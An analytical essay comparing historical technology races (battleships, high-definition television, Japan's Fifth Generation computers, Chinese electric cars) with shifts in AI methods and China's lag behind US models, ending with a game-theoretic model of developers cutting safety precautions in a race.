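In 1905, Britain had the world's largest navy and began building HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that would make the rest of the British fleet obsolete. A typical battleship at the time carried four 12-inch guns and a mixture of smaller ones. Dreadnought had ten 12-inch guns and could fire eight of them to one side (Abbatiello, 2016, *Dreadnought, HMS*). Its turbines, the first in a battleship, let it cruise at almost 21 knots, compared with 15 to 18 for older ships.

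The Italian engineer Vittorio Cuniberti had publicised the idea in 1903, and the American, Italian and Japanese navies were planning similar ships. Admiral John Fisher, the head of Britain's Royal Navy, decided to build one before they did. Fisher's yard saved time by using guns and turrets already made for other ships, and Dreadnought entered service in December 1906, 14 months after work began. The US Navy took over three years to complete its first two ships of this kind, and Germany's first entered service in 1909.

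Critics accused Fisher of throwing away Britain's huge advantage in older battleships. Germany could now start almost level. Its naval minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, wanted a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's (Bönker, 2015, *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*). Germany planned to build three large ships a year from 1906 and four a year from 1908. The figures below include battlecruisers, which were faster than battleships and had thinner armour.

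| What is counted | Britain | Germany | Germany as a share of Britain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older battleships, once both had finished their last ones in 1908 | about 50 | 24 | 48% |
| Dreadnought types at the outbreak of war in 1914 (Abbatiello) | 29 | 17 | 59% |
| Dreadnought types in service or under construction in 1914 (Bönker) | 45 | 26 | 58% |

History Learning's *The Naval Race 1906 to 1914* gives higher totals for 1914 (38 British ships and 24 German), probably because it counts some unfinished ones. In its yearly figures, Germany came closest in 1912, with 18 ships to Britain's 27, exactly the two-thirds Tirpitz wanted. Britain then widened its lead again.

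The critics were partly right. The new design helped Germany narrow the gap, but by less than the table suggests, since Germany was building quickly anyway. If both countries had added the same number of ships to their old fleets, Germany would have reached about 52% of Britain's total instead of 59%. If Fisher had waited, another navy would probably have made Britain's old battleships obsolete first.

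Britain stayed ahead because its shipyards, gun factories and tax revenue were as useful for dreadnoughts as for older battleships. After a public panic in 1909 about German shipbuilding, the British government paid for many more ships and raised taxes. Germany found it increasingly hard to raise money for its own ships. Bönker judges that the race was decided almost as soon as it began, though German naval leaders would not admit it.

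### Japan's high-definition television

NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, began research on high-definition television in 1964. In the 1980s, when Japanese companies led the world in making television sets, NHK had a working system and wanted other countries to adopt it as a global standard. European governments blocked the proposal in 1986. Japan started regular test broadcasts by satellite in 1989, years before anyone else, though the first sets cost tens of thousands of dollars.

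NHK's system transmitted an analogue signal, a continuously varying wave. A high-definition picture contains far too much information for an ordinary television channel, so the Japanese system used a wide satellite channel. American regulators, who set up a committee on the subject in 1987, wanted a signal that could fit in one of the narrow channels their broadcasters already had.

In 1990, General Instrument, an American maker of cable television equipment, proposed turning the picture into digital data and compressing it. Much of a picture stays the same from one frame to the next, so the transmitter can mostly send the changes. This let engineers cut the data from roughly a billion bits a second to about 19 million. By 1993 the American committee had rejected the analogue systems, and the remaining competitors had combined their digital designs. The United States approved a digital standard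 in 1996 and began broadcasting in 1998. Japan began digital high-definition broadcasts by satellite in 2000 and closed its analogue service in 2007.

This looks like a textbook case of leapfrogging. Japan had spent 25 years on analogue technology and had launched a satellite service, while the United States had little to lose and could wait for digital compression to improve. American companies also had a lot of relevant experience from computing and telecommunications. Low wages, which are important in the theory of Brezis and colleagues, played no part.

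But the United States gained little from being first, because making good screens cheaply turned out to be worth more than inventing the signal. Most countries chose a European digital standard, and much of South America chose one based on Japan's. South Korea's LG took control of Zenith, the last big American television maker, in 1995. Ten years after the first American broadcasts, the largest seller of television sets was Samsung, also from South Korea, and Japanese companies were still among its main rivals.

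### The Fifth Generation

Japan's Fifth Generation project is the closest historical parallel to a state-backed search for a new AI paradigm. In 1982, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry set up a research institute in Tokyo to build a new kind of computer within ten years. The government spent about $400 million on the project.

The new machines would reason from facts and rules, using many processors at once, rather than follow a list of instructions as ordinary computers do. For example, a machine given a list of parents and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent could work out who a person's grandparents were. The planners hoped that this approach, called logic programming, would lead to computers that could understand speech, translate languages and give expert advice. The central ideas came from Europe, where researchers in Marseille had created the logic programming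 language Prolog in 1972.

Japan was quickly catching up with the United States in computers, and the announcement caused alarm abroad. The American, British and European authorities all started their own large computing programmes within about two years.

By 1992 the institute had built machines with hundreds of processors. They could draw logical conclusions very quickly but had few practical uses. People still had to write most of the facts and rules by hand, and the machines could not learn common sense from experience. Meanwhile, the makers of ordinary microprocessors, who sold far more chips and could spend far more on improving them, had made general-purpose computers fast enough to run the same kind of program. The ministry offered the project's software free to anyone, but it attracted little interest.

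American companies came out of the decade stronger. In 1992, Intel overtook Japan's NEC as the world's largest chipmaker, and Microsoft was supplying the software for most personal computers. Japan had adopted a new paradigm first, with generous funding and good engineers, but it chose the wrong one. The project still met many of its technical goals, and brain-inspired chips could likewise meet theirs without proving useful. Hala Point's operations per second and Darwin Monkey's neuron count only measure progress towards a particular kind of machine.

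However, the failure hardly affected the position of Japan's big computer companies, which lent researchers to the institute but kept developing ordinary computers. A country can be wrong about a new paradigm without much harm if it keeps working on the existing one, as China is doing with LLMs.

### China and the electric car

China tried for decades to catch up with foreign makers of petrol cars. In 2000, Wan Gang, an engineer who had worked for Audi in Germany, suggested to the government that China concentrate on cleaner vehicles instead, because foreign companies had less of a lead in them. Wan became science minister in 2007, and the government began subsidising electric vehicles in 2009.

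Scientists in Britain, the United States and Japan, not China, developed the lithium-ion battery, which Sony first sold in 1991. An American university laboratory published the cheaper iron-phosphate version that many Chinese cars now use. Tesla released its first electric sports car in 2008, and Nissan released the Leaf, the first modern electric car to sell in large numbers, in 2010.

The early results were poor. Chinese buyers bought only about 8,000 electric cars in 2011, less than half as many as Americans did. A decade after the Nissan Leaf went on sale, Tesla was the leading maker of electric cars, Europeans bought more of them than the Chinese did, and foreign brands still sold over 60% of all cars in China.

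Then the position changed quickly. Chinese brands' share of their home market rose from 38% in 2020 to 65% in 2024. In 2023, China overtook Japan as the largest exporter of cars of all kinds. By 2024, Chinese buyers accounted for almost two-thirds of the world's electric car sales. BYD, which began as a battery company, sold about 2.3 million fully electric cars in 2025, compared with Tesla's 1.6 million.

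The theory of Brezis and colleagues fits the rise of electric cars in China well. Electric cars were at first expensive and had a short range, so they looked worse to companies that made excellent engines. Skill with engines was not much use in making batteries. China had lower wages, and battery prices then fell by about 90%. China also had advantages that are not part of the theory: it already made batteries for the world's phones, and it had the largest car market. Scott Kennedy, an American specialist on China's economy, estimated government support for the industry at $231 billion between 2009 and 2023.

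Neuromorphic chips are the kind of brain-inspired AI most likely to follow this path, but the electric-car strategy took about 15 years to succeed. At the same pace, a similar effort in brain-inspired chips that began now would succeed around 2041. China's total investment in brain-inspired AI, 3 billion yuan, is less than 0.2% of Kennedy's figure.

### When the lead changed hands

| Technology | Source of the main idea | First to adopt it | Leader before | Leader about ten years later |
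| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All-big-gun battleship | Italy | Britain | Britain | Britain |
| Digital high-definition television | United States | United States | Japan, in analogue broadcasting and sets | No single leader in broadcasting standards, South Korea in sets |
| Logic-based computers | France and Britain | Japan | United States | United States |
| Modern electric cars | Britain, Japan and the United States | Japan and the United States | Germany, Japan and the United States, in cars generally | The American company Tesla, then Chinese companies |

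Having the idea first gave little advantage in any of these cases. Cuniberti's navy did not gain control of the seas, and General Instrument did not dominate television. Once an idea was published, the advantage went to whoever could make the product well and in large numbers.

Incumbents were most vulnerable when they had to replace their factories and skills as well as their designs. Fisher could build dreadnoughts in the same yards that had built the old ships, and even reuse the guns, but a car company such as Volkswagen could not so easily turn an engine plant into a battery plant. The leading AI companies would likewise be much more vulnerable to a brain-like method that needed new hardware than to one that ran on the graphics chips they already use.

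Kasper and the other lithography companies are the exception, because they lost their lead without needing to replace much equipment. They tried to switch to the new technology but did it badly. So an AI company that owns the right chips could still fail if it ran a brain-like system with habits it learned from LLMs. It would probably have more chances to recover than Kasper, a small firm, because a company like Google can afford several failed attempts.

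Followers also needed time. China invested in electric cars for about 15 years before it clearly led the industry, and Germany could not build dreadnoughts fast enough to catch up in eight years. The time a follower has depends on how long the leader hesitates. The switch to digital television was quick because American regulators set a goal that the Japanese system could not meet. Leading carmakers hesitated for years because petrol cars were still profitable. Today's AI leaders may be slow to abandon LLMs for a similar reason, but they made their fortunes by adopting deep learning early, and they watch for new methods more closely than the carmakers did.

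### How often technology jumps

All four races lasted for years, but Byrnes expects brain-like AI to go from obscurity to superintelligence in two years or less. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps of this kind in the history of technology.

The researchers gathered about 90 suggestions of possible jumps, from members of the public and from their own searches, as AI Impacts (2019) explains in its account of the method. They completed studies of 21 areas, such as bridges, ships and explosives, and tracked progress on 38 measures within them. They expressed the size of each jump in years:

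size of jump = years the old trend would have needed to make the same progress − years that actually passed

If a record stands at 600 units and rises by two units a year, it will take 100 years to reach 800. An invention that raises it to 800 after five years makes a jump worth 95 years of progress. AI Impacts called a jump "large" if it was worth at least 100 years of progress, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the break unmistakable.

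Ten events produced large, robust jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes each of them.

| Event | What jumped | Approximate size in years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
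| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

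On average, each measure had a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any year, or about 1% in a decade. These jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress. These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers deliberately looked for cases that seemed sudden. Neither of the study's two AI measures, for playing chess and recognising images, had a jump equal to ten or more years of progress.

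Grace's descriptions are more informative than the average. Aircraft had been getting faster for years before 1919, but they could not cross the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles. The first flight across raised the record crossing speed to about four times that of a ship. Steady progress can therefore look sudden if a technology is useless below some threshold. Byrnes makes a similar claim, that a partial copy of the brain's learning method would do nothing that LLMs cannot. Someone who had tracked the range of aircraft could have predicted the jump, but nobody knows what to track for a brain-like method.

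Nuclear weapons are the best precedent for a scientific discovery that quickly produced something enormously more powerful. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, and the United States used a bomb less than seven years later, after spending about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Byrnes expects a small group to develop brain-like AI with little money, but the bomb was not developed that way.

A large jump also did not guarantee a lasting lead. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the Americans. It was also first to test an intercontinental missile, in 1957, but the United States had several times as many by the early 1960s. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to affect the war much. The Great Eastern was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship but lost money for years.

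Progress was often faster after a sudden jump. Fifteen of the 38 measures had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those 15, such a change coincided with a jump. Grace presents this as a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds for AI, a rival that fell behind after a sudden jump would have to catch a leader that was improving faster than before.

### The races nobody recorded

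The four races, like the cases that theorists use, are skewed toward technologies that changed something, because those are the ones people write histories about. If a new paradigm fails without attracting attention, its rivals never have to respond, so historians have no race to describe. The Fifth Generation is an unusual failure because it alarmed other governments enough to leave a record.

A history of the lithography industry that covered only changes of leadership would suggest that new machines usually defeat incumbents, because it would leave out unsuccessful technologies. Henderson and Clark chose the industry partly because it offered several examples of the effect they wanted to study. They briefly mention that engineers had also developed machines using X-rays and ion beams, which were far more radical than the machines that made Canon or Nikon a leader. X-ray lithography attracted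 large investments in the United States and Japan but never became a standard way to make chips.

The car industry has a similar example in Toyota, which bet heavily on hydrogen and launched the Mirai, a fuel-cell car, in 2014. Toyota sold fewer than 30,000 Mirais in ten years. If hydrogen had succeeded, Toyota might now be the standard example of an incumbent that mastered a new technology early.

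The distortion could be large. If four of 20 new paradigms succeeded and three of those took the lead from an incumbent, the true rate would be three in 20, or 15%. But if historians recorded all four successes and only one of the 16 failures, the lead would appear to change hands in three of five cases, or 60%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but any estimate based on famous races will be too high unless it allows for the missing failures.

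The SyNAPSE programme and the Human Brain Project both produced working brain-inspired machines and useful science, but neither changed who led in AI. They are unlikely to appear in a history of technology races because no incumbent had to respond to them.

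## What earlier changes of method did to leads in AI

AI has also changed methods several times, and the effects are easier to measure than in cars or battleships because rivals tested their systems on the same benchmarks. Deep learning replaced hand-designed image recognition in 2012. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, which later replaced the LSTM in most language work. In 2024 OpenAI released LLMs that reason at length before answering, and other developers soon copied the idea.

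### From Toronto to Google

In the ImageNet competition, every team trained its program on the same 1.2 million photographs, and the program then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. A program had five guesses for each photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. The early winners relied on rules that engineers wrote by hand to pick out edges and textures.

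In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered the ImageNet image-recognition contest with AlexNet, a neural network that learned the whole task from the contest's photographs. Its error rate was 16.4%, about ten points lower than the runner-up's.

| Year | Winner | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | NEC and the University of Illinois, hand-designed features | 28.2% |
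| 2011 | Xerox's European laboratory, hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto, AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | Google, GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | Momenta, a Beijing start-up, and Oxford, SENet | 2.25% |

The error rate on ImageNet fell by 2.4 points in the year before AlexNet, and then by 9.4 points with AlexNet. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of about three years of progress, though it had only two earlier results from which to estimate the trend. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' report, treats the scores as comparable across years even though some categories changed before 2012.

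AlexNet was the only deep learning program entered in the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, and there had been none in 2010 or 2011. After it won, rivals switched quickly, and by 2014 nearly every entry used deep learning, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that a trained person gets about 5% of the contest's photographs wrong and that ResNet did better in 2015, three years after AlexNet's win, though only on this one narrow task.

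AlexNet is the episode most like the one Byrnes predicts. The main ideas were decades old, most specialists had given up on them, and the team was tiny. But the method also needed cheap, fast graphics chips and a large set of labelled photographs, which did not exist until 2009. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in under a week on two Nvidia gaming cards.

In December 2012, Hinton ran an auction from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe to sell the company that the three-person Toronto team had set up a few months earlier (Metz, 2021, *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*). Google won with a bid of $44 million, against Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind, then an independent British start-up, according to a 3M company blog. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, told MIT Technology Review that Google had asked Hinton whether he would like to "run models that are 100 times bigger than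 anyone else's".

Other large companies hired the rest of the field's leaders. The Conversation's *AI cheating scandal makes machine learning sound like a sport it isn’t* lists Yann LeCun at Facebook and Andrew Ng at Baidu, and notes that Google paid £400 million for DeepMind. The newcomers who had made the discovery were working for already rich companies within about two years.

Canada gained less from its early support than it might have. CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, funded Hinton and his collaborators when neural networks were unfashionable, but Google acquired the best-known team. China's state institutes could also lose a discovery to a foreign company, although Google could hardly buy a Beijing laboratory today. China caught up quickly in image recognition. Baidu was close to the leaders by 2015, and a research institute of the Chinese police ministry won the 2016 competition.

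### Google's invention, OpenAI's lead

Google was a leader in machine translation when its researchers published the transformer in June 2017. The new design beat the best earlier systems by about two points on a 100-point scale of similarity to human translations. It also needed much less training, three and a half days on eight graphics chips for one of the language pairs. This was a good result, but less dramatic than AlexNet's. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, so an experiment of that size could not show most of its value.

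OpenAI tested the transformer at greater scale. Its first GPT model, in June 2018, had 117 million parameters, and GPT-3, two years later, had 175 billion. Google also built large transformers and used one, BERT, to improve its search engine, but it was slower to offer the public a chatbot. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score and allows comparisons from 2023 onwards. GPT-4 scored 126, and Google's PaLM 2, released two months later, scored 115. Anthropic matched GPT-4 in February 2024, almost a year after GPT-4's release, and the first Google model in the data to match it appeared in May, after 14 months. The data leave out Gemini Ultra, which Google released in February and presented as a rival to GPT-4, so Google's real delay may have been nearer 11 months. Google first topped the index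 in March 2025, nearly eight years after it published the transformer.

Google had the inventors, the chips and the money, so this delay shows that an incumbent may not make the most of a new method. By 2023 it had also lost all eight people who wrote the transformer paper, one of them to OpenAI. Sutskever, who had come to Google with Hinton, had already left in 2015 to help found OpenAI.

Chinese developers started early but were slow to catch up. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, released its first GLM language model in March 2021, ten months after GPT-3, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, a US government testing centre. But Epoch AI estimates that no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024. That 14-month gap is the longest it has recorded between the two countries.

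### Learning to reason

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train one by giving an LLM problems whose answers a computer can check, and using reinforcement learning to make it more likely to produce chains that end in correct answers.

OpenAI's new reasoning model beat 62% of human competitors on problems from the programming site Codeforces, while the earlier GPT-4o beat 11%, according to *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry*. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, using an S-shaped curve fitted to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's earlier models. On difficult science questions, it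 would have needed about nine times as much. Across the tests and models examined, the central estimate was about tenfold, with individual results ranging from no gain to 100-fold.

The extra training probably added less than 20% to the compute. But reasoning also made the models more expensive to run. One of Anthropic's models wrote 10 to 20 times as much text when it reasoned. Epoch AI attributes about half of that model's gain to the extra training and half to the longer answers. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed no improvement.

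OpenAI hid o1-preview's full chains of reasoning from users, which made the method harder to copy. DeepSeek still released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks after o1-preview came out. In January 2025 it released R1, along with the model's weights and a description of how it was trained. The table uses Epoch AI's scores and release dates to show when each company first matched o1-preview.

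| Company | Country | First model to match o1-preview | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | China | R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| Google | US | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, January 2025 | 4 months |
| Anthropic | US | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 5 months |
| xAI | US | Grok 3, April 2025 | 7 months |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3, April 2025 | 7 months |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 10 months |
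| Zhipu AI | China | GLM-4.6, September 2025 | 13 months |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 19 months |

DeepSeek beat Google by one day. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is a guess. It also notes that a follower who understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model, so DeepSeek's four months left little time to work out the method. Knowing that something is possible probably helps a lot. Academics with few resources came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months.

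Dario Amodei gave another reason for the quick catch-up in an essay quoted in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*. He said that in January 2025, companies were still spending so little on this kind of training that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. A developer with few chips could afford that. Amodei expected spending to rise to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars, when a large stock of chips would matter again.

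Meta had plenty of chips and still fell behind. In July 2024 its best model was one point behind the leader on Epoch AI's index. Nine months later it released Llama 4, which did not use the new method of long chains of reasoning, and was almost 12 points behind. Llama 4 had other weaknesses, so the change of method explains only part of the decline. A year after Llama 4, Meta's Muse Spark had cut the gap to six points.

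### Measuring the acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined how the switch to reasoning models affected the pace of progress. Its four measures were Epoch AI's index, a combined score from several mathematics tests, WeirdML (a set of unusual machine learning problems), and the time horizon calculated by the evaluation group METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The paper used the logarithm of the time horizon, so steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line.

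They then fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line, meaning a constant pace since 2023. Another used separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which rises to infinity on a particular date.

A flexible curve can fit old results well and still be useless for forecasting, so the researchers tested each curve on models that hadn't been used to fit it. They fitted the curve to the early data, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more model to the data and repeated the process. The main findings held up when they also checked whether leaving out a few results changed which curve did best, and whether counting only record-breaking releases instead of every major one made a difference.

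On three of the measures, the curves that allowed for acceleration predicted later models better than a single straight line. The pair of separate lines predicted best overall, with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and progress two to three times as fast afterwards. Several other curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. In its September update, Epoch AI estimated the rate at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models.

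| On Epoch AI's index | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Trend for non-reasoning models, September 2024 | 132.6 |
| Trend for reasoning models, September 2024 | 137.3 |
| Non-reasoning trend extended to June 2026 | about 144 |
| Best model, June 2026 | 162.5 |

The initial jump of 4.7 points equaled about nine months of progress at the old pace, much less than AlexNet's jump. The faster pace that followed mattered more. At the old pace, the best score of June 2026 would not have arrived until about 2029. This is only a rough guide to the new method's value, because without it developers would have put their money and effort into something else. A point on the index also may not represent the same amount of ability at 160 as at 130.

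Only WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model just five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the tasks developers have recently trained models for. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a change reliably. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

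An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the acceleration in its index to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, so the timing doesn't match exactly. The arrival of reasoning models is still the best explanation for the acceleration, but "reasoning" covers several changes that developers made at around the same time, including using more reinforcement learning and spending more compute on each answer.

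Faster progress also makes a given lead more valuable. When the frontier moved 6 points a year, a follower seven months behind trailed by 3.5 points. At 14 points a year, the same delay leaves it more than 8 points behind.

### China's lag since GPT-4

The next table uses Epoch AI's September scores and, like Epoch AI, treats models within one point of each other as equal. Epoch AI has revised some scores, so the delay for GPT-4 is 15 months instead of the 14 it first reported.

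| American model | First Chinese model to match it | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Alibaba's Qwen2, June 2024 | 15 months |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5, September 2024 | 4 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| o1, December 2024 | DeepSeek's updated R1, May 2025 | 5 months |
| o3, April 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 7 months |
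| GPT-5, August 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, March 2026 | 8 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5 months |

Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which was not a reasoning model, matched GPT-4o four months before R1 came out, so R1 can't be credited with closing the gap. Catching up was easier then because the frontier had risen by less than three points in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* uses a different set of tests and finds that the first match was DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o. By either measure, the new method did not leave China further behind at first.

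The delay then doubled, from four months to eight, as American companies spent more on reasoning training. Amodei's argument implies this pattern, and *How far behind are open models?* also finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1. The gap narrowed again in 2026. Cheaper training materials may be one reason. According to the newsletter Interconnects, leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new practice tasks, which suppliers later sell at a steep discount to fast followers, many of them Chinese.

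Other tests from 2026 give similar delays. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in the spring. It found Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, about as capable as a six-month-old OpenAI model. GLM-5.2 matched the best American models at competition mathematics but scored 42% on CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, also from Zhipu, six to seven months behind at hacking. All of these delays are longer than Raschka's three months for December.

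### Companies change places more than countries do

The leading company changed with the method. Google lost its early advantage in transformers to OpenAI. Anthropic had the highest score on Epoch AI's index in the summer of 2024, then lost the lead to OpenAI's first reasoning models. Google also led briefly before Anthropic regained the top score, which happened only in June 2026 and by a margin too small to be certain that it was ahead.

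The leading country did not change. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. A country's lead is the lead of its best company, so one firm's mistake does little to reduce that lead if another firm in the country is close behind. When Google was slow to exploit the transformer, OpenAI was nearby, with access to the same chips and investors and many of the same researchers. China is protected in a similar way, since Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have taken turns matching American models.

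A brain-inspired method could therefore ruin a particular American company without ending the United States' lead. China would take the lead only if a Chinese developer got ahead of every American rival, including any that switched to the new method immediately.

### What rivals did not have to replace

Developers could follow quickly because each new method used equipment they already had or could easily buy. AlexNet's rivals needed gaming cards costing a few hundred dollars each. The transformer suited graphics chips even better than the LSTM did. Reasoning models ran on the same chips, and developers could make them by applying the new training to an LLM they had already built, as DeepSeek did when it made R1 from V3.

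The learning method also stayed the same, since AlexNet, the transformer and R1 were all trained by gradient descent. Deep learning was the hardest of these changes for existing experts because it made much of the image specialists' work obsolete. But those specialists could learn the new skills from published papers and free software, and most did so within two years.

A brain-like learning algorithm that ran on graphics chips might spread almost as fast. But developers might find their existing LLMs of little use as a starting point, and their engineers' experience with gradient-based training might not carry over. A neuromorphic chip would spread far more slowly, because rivals would need factories to make it as well as the idea behind it.

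The Toronto and Google teams also published their methods, and OpenAI put o1-preview on sale, so rivals knew at once that there was something to copy. Byrnes expects the developers of brain-like AGI to sell nothing until very late. The delays in the tables all start from a public release, so they don't include any earlier period when rivals couldn't copy a method because they didn't know about it.

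This record also leaves out methods that failed to spread. In 2017 Hinton proposed capsule networks, which group artificial neurons to keep track of an object's position and angle, partly because he thought standard image networks worked too differently from human vision. Capsule networks did well on small tests but never replaced the standard designs. A company that adopted them early because of Hinton's success with AlexNet would have gained no advantage over its rivals.

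## How rivals and governments would respond

A company that learned of a rival's better method would want to catch up quickly and might skip safety tests to save time. How many it skips may depend on what it knows about its rivals. Governments would also have a problem, because many of their tools for slowing or monitoring AI development rely on counting chips.

### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a simple mathematical model of such a race. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of caution between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Caution slows a team down:

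score = capability − caution

The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If its caution is 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working safely and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone. When µ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners. When µ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally skilled and the least cautious one wins.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

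Suppose two teams are racing, with µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows either team's capability. If both choose a caution of 0.8, each has an even chance of winning and an expected value of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. But a team that cuts its caution to 0.7 raises its chance of winning to 59.5% and its expected value to about 0.42. Its rival has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where neither can gain by changing its own choice (a Nash equilibrium).

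| Team A's caution, with team B at 0.5 | A's chance of winning | A's expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 59.5% | 0.238 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 0.6 | 40.5% | 0.243 |

The race then ends in disaster half the time. Both teams would prefer to stay at 0.8, where the risk is only 20%, but neither can rely on the other to do so. For n teams, the equilibrium is

caution = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

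With five teams instead of two, caution falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80%. A cheap brain-like method that let many small groups join the race could therefore make it more dangerous, even if the newcomers cared about safety as much as today's companies do. Reducing enmity makes the race safer. If e were 0.5, the two teams in the example would take full precautions.

### When teams know where they stand

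How cautious the two teams are depends on what they know about each other's capability. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its caution at half that number. If both capabilities are public, the leader's caution equals its lead. For example, a leader with a capability of 0.9 facing a follower with 0.6 chooses a caution of 0.3, which gives it a score of 0.6. The follower could match that score only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster, so it doesn't try.

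The risk of disaster in that example is 70%. If the follower's capability were 0.1, the leader could have a caution of 0.8 without losing its lead, and the risk would be 20%. Knowing a rival's position is therefore reassuring when the rival is far behind and dangerous when it is close. The table gives the average risk for two teams with full enmity, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

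| Importance of skill (µ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both teams' capabilities are public, even a strong team takes large risks if its rival is close behind. But public knowledge can also lower the risk. With µ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both capabilities are public.

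### A leader nobody can see

Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to the case in which teams know nothing. Organisations knew what resources they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Scaling has since made the race more public, because companies can estimate how far along their rivals are from benchmark scores and chip counts.

If a small group secretly had a working brain-like method, that public information would be misleading. Google and OpenAI would compare their progress with each other's and overlook the group ahead of both. The model does not cover a race in which one team is informed and the others are mistaken, but it suggests how the hidden leader might behave. If the leader believed nobody was close, it could take its time over safety. But it could not be sure, because another hidden group might be just behind it.

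The development of the first atomic bomb shows the danger of this kind of doubt. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes how the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged a delay for more calculations. The calculations made ignition look very unlikely, though some worry remained until the first test. The United States pressed on partly because it did not know how close Germany was to building a bomb. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to help develop the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

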